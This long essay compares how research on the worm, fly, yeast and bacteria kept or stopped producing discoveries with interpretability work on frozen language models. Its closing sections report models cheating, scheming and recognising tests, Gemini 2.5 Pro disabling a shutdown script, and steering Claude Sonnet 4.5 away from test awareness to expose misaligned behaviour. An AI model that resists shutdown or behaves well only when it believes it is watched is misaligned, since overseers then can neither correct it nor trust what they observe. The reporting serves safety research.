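In 1985, a year before the wiring diagram was published, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used a draft of it and their laser experiments to explain how the worm escapes a light touch. Researchers have kept revising that explanation, so it is a good example of what forty more years of study can add to the understanding of a circuit that once seemed fully explained.

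### How the worm escapes a touch

A worm crawls backward from a light touch near the front of its body and forward from one near the tail. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* (Bozorgmehr, Ardiel and colleagues, 2013) describes the neurons responsible. Three neurons (ALML, ALMR and AVM) sense touch at the front, and two (PLML and PLMR) sense it at the rear. They pass the signal to four pairs of interneurons, which control the motor neurons along the belly. Chalfie's ablations showed that the worm needs the AVD and AVA pairs to back away from a touch at the front, and the PVC and AVB pairs to move forward from a touch at the rear.

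The worm's development provided another test, because the touch neuron AVM develops only after hatching. A tap on the side of the dish stimulates both ends of the animal. Young worms, which have two touch neurons at each end, back up in response to about half of taps. Once AVM joins the circuit, they back up more than 85 percent of the time.

A sixth neuron, PVM, also responds to gentle touch. But the worm can escape without it, and activating it alone doesn't cause an escape, according to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*.

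### Revisions to the touch circuit

For years, biologists thought the pathway through AVD and AVA was the only one that started backward movement. In 2011, *The neural circuits and synaptic mechanisms underlying motor initiation in C. elegans* reported a second. The University of Michigan's *Tiny worms change direction using two human-like neural circuits* compares the first pathway to pressing a gas pedal and the second to releasing a brake. In the second, an interneuron called AIB inhibits another, RIM, which had been suppressing backward movement.

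When researchers kill neurons with a laser, one pathway can mask the loss of another. Killing either AIB or AVA reduces spontaneous reversals by about half in worms on food, and killing both reduces them by about 80 percent, according to *NPR-9, a Galanin-Like G-Protein Coupled Receptor, and GLR-1 Regulate Interneuronal Circuitry*.

The role of RIM is less settled. If RIM is a brake on reversals, activating it should prevent them, but Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that activating it causes them (*Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*). *Behavioral control by depolarized and hyperpolarized states of an integrating neuron* offers a way to reconcile the two results, which is that RIM affects behavior both when it is active and when it is inhibited.

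Kumar and colleagues, at Princeton, mainly wanted to know why a worm is less likely to back away from a touch if it is already turning. They used optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. A camera followed 30 to 40 worms on each plate, and when a worm began to turn, the system shone light on it within about a sixth of a second. Turns last less than two seconds, so someone touching worms by hand would seldom reach one mid-turn. The researchers recorded responses to 97,268 stimuli, 16,544 of them during turns.

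Activating the touch neurons caused fewer reversals during turns than during forward crawling. The same was true of four types of interneuron, including AIB and RIM, but not of AVA. When Kumar and colleagues switched off three types of neuron associated with turning while activating the touch neurons, turning worms reversed about as often as worms crawling forward. They concluded that the turning neurons block the touch signal before it reaches AVA. They tested AVA with 191 stimuli during turns, so they could have missed a small effect. They also couldn't activate AVD alone, so its role is still unknown.

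Biologists had thought that the neurons AVA and AVB inhibit each other, so that the worm moves in only one direction at a time. *A tonically active master neuron modulates mutually exclusive motor states* (2024) found that AVA influences both forward and backward movement, and that the two neurons are neither equivalent nor strictly opposed.

Researchers are still publishing new work on the other half of the circuit. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* (2025) found that worms need a gene called *cfi-1* in PVC, but not in their motor neurons, to respond to touch at the rear.

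### From single neurons to whole-brain recordings

The table gives some of the main steps in research on worm behavior.

| Year | Finding or advance | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Circuit for escaping a gentle touch | Laser ablation, draft wiring diagram |
| 1990 | Worms learn to ignore repeated taps | Observation, scored by hand |
| 1991–1993 | Neurons for taste and smell | Laser ablation |
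| 1998 | Gene that affects whether worms feed in groups | Genetic comparison of wild strains |
| 2005 | Control of worm movement with light | Optogenetics |
| 2008 | Young worms sleep before they molt | Behavioral tests |
| 2011 | Second pathway for backward movement | Imaging, optogenetics, ablation, electrical recording |
| 2015 | Brain-wide activity follows a repeating cycle | Calcium imaging |
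| 2021 | Reliable identification of recorded neurons | NeuroPAL color labels |
| 2021 | Neural activity throughout mating | Calcium imaging in moving males |
| 2023 | What each type of neuron encodes about behavior | Whole-brain imaging with NeuroPAL |
| 2023 | Turning blocks the response to touch | Automated tracking, optogenetics |

*Odorant-selective genes and neurons mediate olfaction in C. elegans* (1993) used laser ablation to find the neurons that detect airborne chemicals. These neurons differ from the ones that detect attractive chemicals dissolved in water, so the worm seems to have separate senses of smell and taste.

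Learning was harder to study. Catharine Rankin and colleagues tapped the dish 40 times and found that worms backed up a shorter distance as the taps went on. After an electric shock the response grew again, so the worms weren't just tired. In later experiments, training with taps did not affect spontaneous reversals or the worm's retreat from heat, both of which use the same interneurons. The change is therefore probably in the touch neurons or in their synapses onto the interneurons.

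Researchers did not find the first gene known to affect this learning until 2000. Bozorgmehr and colleagues blamed the slow pace on the method, since researchers usually tested one worm at a time and scored each response by hand. Testing a single strain took 10 to 40 hours. Researchers later used an automated tracker that follows many worms at once to test 33 mutant strains in a pilot study, which would have taken at least 330 hours by the old method.

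Researchers identified a gene behind social feeding before they worked out the circuit. Some wild strains of the worm feed in clumps and others feed alone, and in 1998 Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced the difference to one gene, *npr-1*. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues, 2019) describes a neuron called RMG as a hub joined by gap junctions to several sensory neurons. The activity of *npr-1* in this hub helps determine whether a worm avoids a chemical signal from other worms or gathers with them.

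By then, biologists could also watch neurons' activity through calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. According to DiLoreto and colleagues, the first whole-brain recordings of immobilized worms covered about 100 neurons. The neurons' combined activity followed a repeating cycle whose stages corresponded to crawling forward, slowing, reversing and turning. Two other groups then recorded about 80 neurons at once in freely moving worms.

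Identifying the glowing cells was difficult before NeuroPAL. *Symmetries and synchronization from whole-neural activity in C. elegans connectome* (2024) used its labels to identify neurons recorded from head to tail in eight immobilized worms for ten minutes each. Atanas, Kim and colleagues had already related the activity of each type of neuron to behavior in freely moving worms. Many types reflected several behaviors at once, and some reflected what the worm had done shortly before.

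Mating is among a worm's most complicated behaviors. Quanta Magazine's *New Brain Maps Can Predict Behaviors* describes a 2021 study that recorded neural activity in eight males as they searched for a partner, mated and rested. The patterns were consistent enough that the researchers could predict what a ninth male was doing from its neural activity. They then killed one of the five neurons involved in wrapping around the partner, and the male could no longer wrap around it.

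### New jobs for familiar neurons

Some discoveries concerned neurons whose function biologists thought they already knew. For example, researchers had linked the neuron ALA to sleep before *The Caenorhabditis elegans interneuron ALA is (also) a high-threshold mechanosensor* (2013) reported that it responds when someone picks the worm up. ALA responded even in worms with a mutation that destroys the neurons already known to sense strong touch, so it probably detects the contact directly.

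AFD, which senses temperature, has had a similar history. *Temperature- and Touch-Sensitive Neurons Couple CNG and TRPV Channel Activities* (2012) used the wiring diagram to find out where AFD sends its signal about painful heat. The two main candidates in the diagram were AIY and AIB. Killing AIB reduced the share of worms that retreated from heat at the head from 94 to 33 percent. Killing AFD as well made no significant difference, which suggests that the signal travels mainly through AIB.

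Thirteen years later, Rosero and Bai (2025), in *AFD Thermosensory Neurons Mediate Tactile-Dependent Locomotion Modulation in C. elegans*, found that AFD also helps the worm adjust its crawling after experiences of touch. Killing the neuron abolished this adjustment, but damaging the structure it uses to sense temperature did not, so AFD must get information about touch some other way.

Two studies from 2026 use AVA, one of the original touch interneurons, to measure what the worm is deciding. *Efficient pheromone navigation via antagonistic detectors in Caenorhabditis elegans male* reports that when a sex pheromone was delivered separately to the head and tail of immobilized males, detectors at the two ends activated AVA at different concentrations. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* studied an odor that produces both attractive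 and repellent signals. AVA switches on and off spontaneously, so the researchers averaged at least six recordings to see the odor's effect. Both experiments depend on knowing that AVA drives reversals, which biologists learned in the 1980s.

### Contributions outside neuroscience

The most celebrated discoveries from worm research have little to do with behavior and did not depend on the wiring diagram. Sydney Brenner, Robert Horvitz and John Sulston won a Nobel Prize in 2002 for work on how genes control the development of organs and the programmed death of cells. Worm researchers later shared Nobel Prizes for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, and for microRNAs, small molecules that cells use to regulate their genes.

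Citations show a similar pattern. *Visualization of scientific production in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2024), a survey of papers on the worm, lists the 1998 report on RNA interference as the most cited, with 10,944 citations. A microRNA paper and the worm's genome come next, followed by the 1986 wiring diagram. The worm's Nobel Prizes are therefore not evidence that a mapped nervous system keeps yielding discoveries.

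One of these contributions later became a tool for neuroscience. Chalfie shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on green fluorescent protein, which he had used to make the worm's touch neurons glow. The most popular calcium indicator is built from the same protein, so the whole-brain recordings depend on it too.

### Papers, neurons and behaviors

The same survey counted 30 papers on the worm in 1980 and 1,136 in 2022, an average increase of about 9 percent a year. The number fell to 1,023 in 2023. Five subject categories, led by biochemistry and cell biology, account for 77 percent of the research. Neuroscience is not among them, although one of the five is a category for multidisciplinary journals. The totals therefore reflect the growth of worm biology as a whole more than the growth of research on behavior.

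No one seems to have published a year-by-year count of neurons with a known function or of behaviors with a known circuit. A rough substitute is the list Sar and colleagues compiled in 2026 of neurons in five well-studied circuits: forward movement, backward movement, chemical sensing, touch, and steering along a chemical gradient. The list covers 123 of the worm's 302 neurons (41 percent) and 44 of the 118 neuron classes in the 1986 diagram.

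Eleven of these 44 classes, with 52 of the 123 individual neurons, already belonged to the touch circuit described in 1985, before the wiring diagram appeared. The circuit's share of neurons is larger than its share of classes because four of the eleven are classes of motor neurons, which have many members.

This count leaves out neurons for feeding, egg laying, sleep and most of mating, but includes PVM even though it has no established role in escaping touch. Sar and colleagues also point out that two of their five circuits, those for chemical sensing and touch, do not fully account for a behavior because they only supply information to the movement circuits.

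Progress on touch alone looks faster. Biologists knew of six neurons for gentle touch in 1985, and by 2014 they had implicated at least 46 in sensing some kind of touch. Much of the increase came from studying harsh touch and touch to the nose, which the original circuit did not cover.

### Did discovery wait for new instruments?

Researchers kept making discoveries in the 1990s with existing methods. They found the neurons for taste and smell with the same laser method that Chalfie had used, and they found *npr-1* through genetics. Learning and backward movement, however, fit well with the reading that discovery slowed after 1986 and recovered only when new instruments arrived. Ten years passed between the first demonstration of learning and the discovery of the first gene involved, and the second pathway for backward movement went unnoticed for 26 years after the first.

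Another reading is that discovery proceeded steadily, with the wiring diagram as a reference. The heat experiments fit this reading because the diagram narrowed the search to a few neurons. The mating research fits it too. According to Scientific American's *Worm Wiring Diagram May Help Us Understand Our Own Nervous System*, Scott Emmons decided in 1999 that a map of the male would be useful. He published the wiring of the male's tail in 2012, and the full map followed in 2019, two years before the mating study. But researchers discovered tap learning and *npr-1* without relying on the diagram.

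The dates best fit the view that the returns from further study differ by type of neuron. Laser ablation worked well on sensory neurons, many of which do something that no other neuron does. It worked less well on interneurons, because one pathway can partly make up for the loss of another, as in self-repair in GPT-2 small. Progress on interneurons came largely from optogenetics and imaging.

It is harder to tell whether each year of work now yields less than it used to. The table lists findings that stood out, so it can't measure a rate. The neuron count suggests a slowdown, since a much larger field took four decades to add the other 33 classes. But most of that field was working on other things, and the questions about behavior had become harder. Chalfie asked whether a worm could escape without a given neuron, while Kumar and colleagues needed tens of thousands of stimuli to find out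 how the same neurons act during a turn.

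## Why flies, bacteria and yeast kept yielding discoveries for a century

Biologists have bred the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in laboratories since about 1900, about sixty years longer than the worm. *The secret lives of Drosophila flies* lists Nobel Prizes for fly research in 1933, 1946, 1995 and 2011, and another followed in 2017 for work on the body's daily clock. The first four were for the role of chromosomes in heredity, producing mutations with X-rays, how genes control embryonic development, and innate immunity. These subjects are largely separate, so the fly's record comes from research on several questions over the century.

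### Morgan's mutants and the first chromosome map

Thomas Hunt Morgan, a biologist at Columbia University, studied heredity in flies because they were easy to breed. According to *Developmental genetics with model organisms*, they needed only half-pint milk bottles and bananas, and produced a new generation every 10 to 14 days. In 1910 Morgan noticed a male with white eyes instead of the usual dark red. He mated it with red-eyed females, and nearly all the offspring had red eyes. White eyes returned in the next generation, but only in males. A gene on the X chromosome, of which males have one copy and females two, would explain this pattern, and the finding helped confirm that chromosomes carry genes.

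With more mutants, the group could work out where on a chromosome each gene lies. When a female makes eggs, her paired chromosomes swap segments. The farther apart two genes are, the more often a swap separates them, so the share of offspring with a new combination of traits is a measure of distance:

*distance* = 100 × (*offspring with a new combination*) / (*all offspring*)

In 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant used this to draw the first genetic map, which showed the X chromosome. The genes for yellow bodies and white eyes were about 1 unit apart, and those for white eyes and vermilion eyes were about 30 units apart. If genes lie in a line, yellow and vermilion should be about 31 units apart, and Sturtevant measured 32.

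### Kohler's "breeder reactor"

In *Lords of the Fly* (1994), the historian Robert Kohler called Morgan's laboratory a breeder reactor, which is a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. To map one mutant, the group had to breed and inspect large numbers of flies, which often included new mutants. Those needed mapping too, so the group acquired new problems faster than it solved old ones. Mapping also became easier over time, because each mapped gene was a landmark for locating others.

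This worked only after Morgan's group had changed the fly. *Technology in scientific practice* describes the first laboratory flies as full of existing mutations that appeared at random and upset the researchers' predictions. The group produced standard flies by inbreeding and exchanged stocks with other laboratories. Kohler regards the standard fly as an artificial animal with its own natural history.

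Researchers later found ways to produce mutants faster. Hermann Muller, another of Morgan's students, showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, and from the 1960s biologists also used a chemical to cause them. According to *Living collections*, a study of the centers that keep fly stocks, geneticists have created several hundred thousand kinds of fly from this species and its close relatives.

Kohler explains why fly researchers didn't run out of problems, but not why the problems stayed worth solving. Biologists learned much less about heredity from the five-hundredth gene on the map than from the fifth. By the 1940s many geneticists had moved to fungi, bacteria and viruses, which were better for finding out what genes are made of and how they work. Fly mutants became more valuable again when biologists had new questions about them.

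### The search for genes that shape the embryo

One such mutant, bithorax, came from Morgan's group and has a second thorax with an extra winglike structure. Cossins recounts in *Lords of the Fly, circa 1910* that the mutation later helped Edward Lewis, a student of Sturtevant's, discover the Hox genes, which determine which body part develops where. Mammals use closely related genes for the same purpose, so the discovery revealed a principle that applies beyond flies.

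Bithorax had turned up by chance, but in the late 1970s Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus set out to find all the genes that shape the fly embryo. They fed males a chemical that causes mutations and bred thousands of separate families, so that some embryos in a family would inherit two copies of the same damaged gene. They examined the embryos that failed to hatch. In 1980 they reported 15 genes that affect how the embryo divides into segments, and some of the mutants lacked every other segment.

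A large screen of this kind also gives an estimate of how much it has missed. As it continues, more and more of the new mutants have damage in genes that the researchers have already found. If all the genes are equally easy to damage, and the researchers have found *m* mutants per gene on average, the expected share of genes still missing is:

*share missed* = *e*^(−*m*)

With five mutants per gene, this is less than 1 percent, and geneticists call the screen saturated. But it is saturated only for genes whose loss visibly deforms the embryo. An embryo that lacks a gene may look normal if the mother put the gene's product into the egg or if another gene can do the same job. Biologists needed different screens to find such genes.

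### Tools that make the next experiment cheaper

In the 1980s, fly researchers learned to insert genes of their choice into flies. *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry* describes some of the tools they have accumulated. Balancer chromosomes keep a mutation stable in a stock for many generations, and libraries of RNA interference lines let researchers silence genes one by one across the genome.

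Another tool, GAL4/UAS, controls where in the body a gene is active. GAL4 is a yeast protein that switches on any gene next to a DNA sequence called UAS. One line of flies makes GAL4 only in certain cells, and another carries the gene of interest next to UAS. When the two lines mate, their offspring switch on the gene only in those cells. Any line of one type can mate with any line of the other, so 1,000 of each would allow a million different experiments. MIT Biology's *Unusual Labmates* reports that a laboratory can develop and test a new GAL4 line in a couple of months, and that central collections keep thousands of them for anyone to use.

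Old mutants can also remain useful for years. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience center at MIT, cites a seizure-causing mutation found in a 2005 screen. Researchers traced the seizures to cells called glia, which retained too much calcium. In 2019 Troy Littleton's laboratory found that the excess calcium stops glia from clearing potassium from around neurons, which makes the neurons too excitable.

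In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a wiring diagram of an adult female fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and a 2026 map covers both the brain and the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Unlike worm biologists, who got their map before they had most of the tools for testing it, fly biologists already had the GAL4 collections. They can often choose a neuron on the map, find a line that makes GAL4 in it, and switch that neuron on or off in a living fly.

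Yeast biologists have shared a database since 1994. It began by combining a genetic map that one biologist had maintained for over 30 years with a physical map from another, as Cherry, Sherlock and Engel (2026) describe in *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*. Biologists on its staff read new papers and record what each one adds about particular genes. By 2025 the database covered about 100,000 papers. Michael Cherry helped found it, so the article's praise is not independent, but by 2020 researchers were using the database in nearly a million sessions a year.

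Shared resources need continuing support. In its December 2025 newsletter, the yeast database SGD (2025) called donations critical because of budget cuts at the US National Institutes of Health. Fly stocks also need constant upkeep, since someone has to keep each one alive from generation to generation.

### Yeast genes that stayed unexplained

In 1996 biologists finished sequencing the genome of baker's yeast, the first for any organism whose cells have a nucleus. More than half of its roughly 6,000 genes had no known role, but researchers quickly explained many of them. The Scientist's *Yeast* reports that Mark Johnston, then president of the Genetics Society of America, extended the trend in a straight line and predicted, not entirely seriously, that biologists would know what every gene did by April Fool's Day 2007.

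In spring 2007, the Saccharomyces Genome Database still listed more than 1,000 yeast genes as uncharacterized. Peña-Castillo and Hughes found this puzzling in *Why are there still over 1,000 uncharacterized yeast genes?* (2007), since yeast had more researchers than genes and mutants existed for virtually every gene. They expected a nearly complete list of functions by about 2020.

This forecast failed too. In *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?*, Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023) found 932 genes of unknown function in the database in June 2023. They also searched about 100,000 papers for yeast gene names. In the late 1990s, about 300 genes a year appeared in the literature for the first time. Twenty-five years later the figure was about 30, although the total number of papers had kept growing.

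Part of this drop was unavoidable, because only 640 of the 6,691 genes on their list had never appeared in a paper. Some of the 640 may not be real genes, since Wood, Lock and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden in plain sight*, left out doubtful ones and counted only 5,914 genes in total. For a more informative measure, Tantoso and colleagues divided each paper among the genes it mentions and recorded when each gene's shares first added up to one whole paper. The number of genes reaching this mark each year has fallen since about 2000, even though some 2,100 still haven't reached it, so the slowdown is not just a result of running out of genes to mention. They estimate that completing the list will take about another 50 years if the slowdown continues.

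The table gives the latest counts for yeast and two kinds of bacteria. The standards differ between rows, so the rows can't be compared.

| Organism | Earlier count of unexplained genes | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | Over 1,000 (2007) | Nearly 950 of more than 6,500 (2025) |
| Fission yeast | 676 (2018) | 616 of 5,058 (December 2025) |
| *E. coli* | 1,600 of 4,623 (2019) | About 1,600 (2026) |
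| Minimal cell, wholly unknown genes only | About 65 (2016) | 56, with functions predicted for about a quarter (2026) |

The 2025 figure for baker's yeast comes from *Yeast gene of unknown function YGL081W is involved in DNA damage response*. Fission yeast, a distant relative, allows the most reliable comparison over time because the same database group used the same kind of measure both times. The group counts a gene as known if researchers have linked it to at least one broad process in the cell, such as DNA replication. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports 616 unknown genes, only 60 fewer than seven years earlier. At that pace, linking the rest to a process would take more than 70 years.

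### Why the remaining genes are harder

Biologists usually look for a gene's function by deleting it and seeing what goes wrong. Wood and colleagues cite a study in which only 34 percent of baker's yeast deletion strains grew differently from normal yeast under standard laboratory conditions. When the researchers varied the chemicals and surroundings, 97 percent did in at least one condition. Laboratories normally grow yeast in conditions that suit it, so genes for coping with stress may seem to do nothing. Wood and colleagues suspect that many genes of unknown function matter in situations that few laboratories imitate, such as surviving inside an insect. Peña-Castillo and Hughes had likewise suggested paying more attention to yeast's life outside the laboratory.

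Growing bacteria in new conditions has helped reveal what their genes do. In *Complex interplay between gene deletions and the environment*, Sondervorst, Nesporova and colleagues (2025) compared images of *E. coli* deletion strains grown on different nutrients and found clues to the roles of five genes whose functions were unknown.

However, an observed effect can be hard to explain. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* combined data from many experiments on deletion strains. It counts 688 yeast genes as uncharacterized, using a narrower definition, and found at least ten strong effects for 527 of them. Only 46 had patterns of effects clear enough to predict a function. For most of these genes, researchers already have data they can't yet interpret, much as they do for a frozen network.

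Automation may speed up the work on individual genes. In *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026) used an automated laboratory called Eve to study a yeast gene they suspected of controlling respiration. Deleting the gene reduced the activity of several groups of respiratory genes while the yeast still had glucose. This fits their hypothesis, but they called the causal link provisional because they had not put the gene back to see whether the effect disappeared. They also tried two computer models of the yeast cell, and the better one correctly predicted the direction of change for at most 23 percent of genes.

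### *E. coli* and the minimal cell

The bacterium *E. coli* may be the best-studied organism. In *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes*, Ghatak, King and colleagues (2019) found that 1,600 of its genes lack experimental evidence showing how they affect the cell, including 111 about which the databases had no information. Earlier counts ranged from 1,431 to about 2,000, mainly because researchers disagreed about what counts as knowing a gene's function. Ghatak and colleagues' standard is strict, since it excludes predictions based only on a gene's similarity to others. The unexplained genes tended to be less active than the rest across 78 sets of conditions, which makes their effects harder to notice.

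*The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* still put the figure at about 1,600 in July 2026. In November, *Whole-proteome structure/function prediction in uropathogenic E. coli* reported that more than 30 percent of the genes in a standard laboratory strain were uncharacterized or poorly described, based on a different database's scores.

Hidden conditions can't explain the gaps in what is known about a much simpler organism. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, nearly all of which it needs to grow at a reasonable speed in a rich laboratory medium. They could not say exactly what 149 of these genes did. They had a general idea for 84, such as the type of chemical reaction involved, but none for the other 65 or so.

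Biologists have since proposed functions for several dozen of the 149. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, studied the proteins from 56 that were still completely unexplained. They used structures from the AI system AlphaFold to compare the proteins' predicted three-dimensional shapes with those of known proteins, and predicted functions for about a quarter. Several resemble parts of bacterial immune systems, which is surprising in a cell with so few nonessential genes. These predictions still need laboratory tests.

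Researchers can thus know that a cell dies without a gene and still not know what the gene does. They also have fewer clues to the function of the unexplained proteins than to that of most others. About 61 percent of the unexplained proteins contain no section that researchers can match to other proteins in databases, compared with 11 percent of all the minimal cell's proteins.

### Lenski's frozen bacteria

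Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment shows what researchers can learn when an organism changes but they keep copies of its earlier forms. In 1988 Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations (log₂(100) ≈ 6.6). Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive and let compete with its descendants.

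The medium contains a little glucose and a larger amount of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. For about 15 years, none of the populations could grow on the citrate. After roughly 31,500 generations, bacteria in one population began to grow on it. The cause might have been a single very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the change more likely.

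Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this by reviving bacteria from many points in that population's history and letting them evolve again. They reported in 2008 that citrate use evolved several more times, but only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, which supports the second explanation. In 2012 Lenski's group identified the key mutation, a duplicated stretch of DNA that put a gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present.

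The long history may matter only under this experiment's conditions. In 2016 Scott Minnich's group reported that ordinary *E. coli* could evolve the same ability to use citrate in as few as 12 generations when citrate was almost the only food left. Lenski's bacteria got fresh glucose every day, so they had less to gain from the first, weak forms of citrate use.

The frozen samples let researchers investigate how citrate use had evolved, but the discovery depended on letting the bacteria change. Researchers could not have learned that this population would start using citrate by studying the 1988 strain alone, however long they studied it.

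### Which of these advantages a frozen network has

A frozen network is easier to copy and share than any of these organisms, and it doesn't need to be kept alive. Tools for networks accumulate too. Bloom released sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small that other researchers could use without training their own, much as biologists use strains from a shared stock collection.

Researchers can also put a frozen network in new conditions by giving it different inputs. Some yeast genes have effects that appear only in certain environments. Similarly, some attention heads in GPT-2 small make it choose the wrong name when a sentence describes someone handing over "the keys". Researchers found these heads by changing the sentences, without changing the weights.

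Researchers can easily change any weight in a copy of a network, which produces far more variants than X-rays ever did in flies. But a mutant fly develops from an egg with the altered gene, so it can show how that gene helps build the body. Editing a trained network is more like killing a neuron in an adult worm. To learn how a change affects the way a network develops, researchers have to train it again, either from the start or from a saved checkpoint, as the Pythia researchers did when they changed the pronouns in the training text.

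Retraining also comes closest to Kohler's breeder reactor, because new networks can do things nobody planned. For example, researchers found the pizza method of modular addition in newly trained networks, and it led to several further studies. Researchers can still discover unexpected abilities in a single frozen network, but only ones it already had when its training ended.

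## Why researchers leave older models for newer ones

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. By 2020 researchers had published well over a hundred studies of it. Within a few years most of the attention had moved to models like GPT-3, which generate text. BERT's weights had not changed, and nobody had shown that further study of them would find nothing new.

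Researchers may leave a model for reasons that don't depend on how much remains to be discovered in it. Some of these can be good reasons, such as when a newer model does things the old one can't, or when findings about the old one don't transfer. Researchers may also leave because a new model brings more readers and better job prospects.

### What happened to BERT

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied language models with little contact between them. The first came from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. In 2019 its members reported, based partly on interventions, that attention in BERT models follows grammatical structure. They also used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal activity.

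Some early probing was unreliable. Without proper comparisons, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers then designed better probes, so their methods were still improving.

The second community grew after 2021, when the Circuits team switched from image models to language models. Many newcomers had no background in language research and joined because they feared that advanced AI would endanger humanity. They published mostly on forums until mid-2023, and in their popular tutorials they often start the field's history in 2021 or 2022. Members of the first community complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper had ignored a large body of work from roughly the previous five years.

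Rediscoveries distort a discovery curve by making the newer model look more productive than it was, as when someone finds in GPT-2 what others had already found in BERT. Research on BERT may also have declined for reasons that have little to do with the model itself, since many of the people developing new tools had never worked on it. Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models only in 2023, so researchers can't have left BERT because of their failure on it.

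### How old the models in published studies are

No one seems to have counted which models interpretability papers study, but there are figures for papers that test what language models can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) identified 18,574 such papers published since 2022 and compared the models they tested with the best available at the time. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on an index that combines many measures of ability. The gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when they had run their tests and used a model with a score on the index, so part of the larger gap may reflect the delay between testing and publication.

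*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family named in a medical study and the study's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached about 33 months. They were switching to newer models, but at little more than half the rate needed to keep up with new releases.

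BERT, GPT-3 and other models of their generation account for 3.4 percent of the 5,775 medical studies whose lag could be calculated. This figure probably undercounts work on BERT, since many people wouldn't call it a large language model, but it is still small given how popular BERT once was.

Using an old model is a serious problem for a paper about what AI can do now, but it matters less for an explanation of how a network works. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old at publication. But it warns that a model's age does not show how durable a mechanism is.

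Interpretability researchers have been slow to give up GPT-2 small. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses it alongside three newer models, partly because it has been studied so much. *MIB* also warns that larger models may use different mechanisms. *What Survives Distillation?* (October 2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. Pythia also remains popular. Without a count, it is hard to say how much of the literature still uses these models.

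There is also little direct evidence on how reviewers treat results from old models. Researchers may avoid such work because they expect a poor reception, in which case the papers whose rejection would show a bias are never written.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for moving on

Neel Nanda, who earlier led the reverse engineering of a network that does modular addition, runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 1, 2025), the team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. It now works on problems it expects to matter for the safety of future AI, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for those problems. In one task, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it.

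The team argued that newer models show behavior that older ones lacked. Some cheat on their tasks or appear to scheme, and some recognize when they are being tested. Researchers can't study how a model recognizes a test in GPT-2 small, because it doesn't have that ability.

The team had also been disappointed by its own results. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made them better at reconstructing a model's activity, but couldn't say how good a reconstruction had to be. It learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders. For example, its prediction that a classifier built from autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data was mostly wrong. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

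Simple methods sometimes worked better than looking inside the model. The team wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't study its internals.

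The team also cites diminishing returns. It expects more discoveries in settings that few people have explored, and thinks it is much easier to have a large impact by studying models that reason at length than by improving sparse autoencoders. It advises against exploring GPT-2 small without a specific purpose, because a researcher could spend months on quirks that don't generalize.

This is a reasonable way to choose a project, but it only compares the next discovery in each model. A newer model can offer the better next discovery even when most of the older model's computation is still unexplained. The team itself wrote that it couldn't rule out that full reverse engineering would succeed with more time and investment.

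### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized a test

The team's main example came from Anthropic's existing alignment tests. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior dropped to 0 percent. But the model often said it was being tested, so it might have behaved worse if it had thought the situation was real.

Anthropic's researchers built a direction much like the refusal direction, using the difference between the model's activity on a description of a test and its activity on a description of a real conversation. They then steered the model away from that direction while it worked through the scenarios. According to Google DeepMind, this revealed misaligned behavior roughly 8 percent of the time.

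In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda said researchers couldn't have done this work a year earlier because models did not yet show the behavior clearly enough. He also said the method that worked needed only a single pair of prompts, while years of research aimed at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing.

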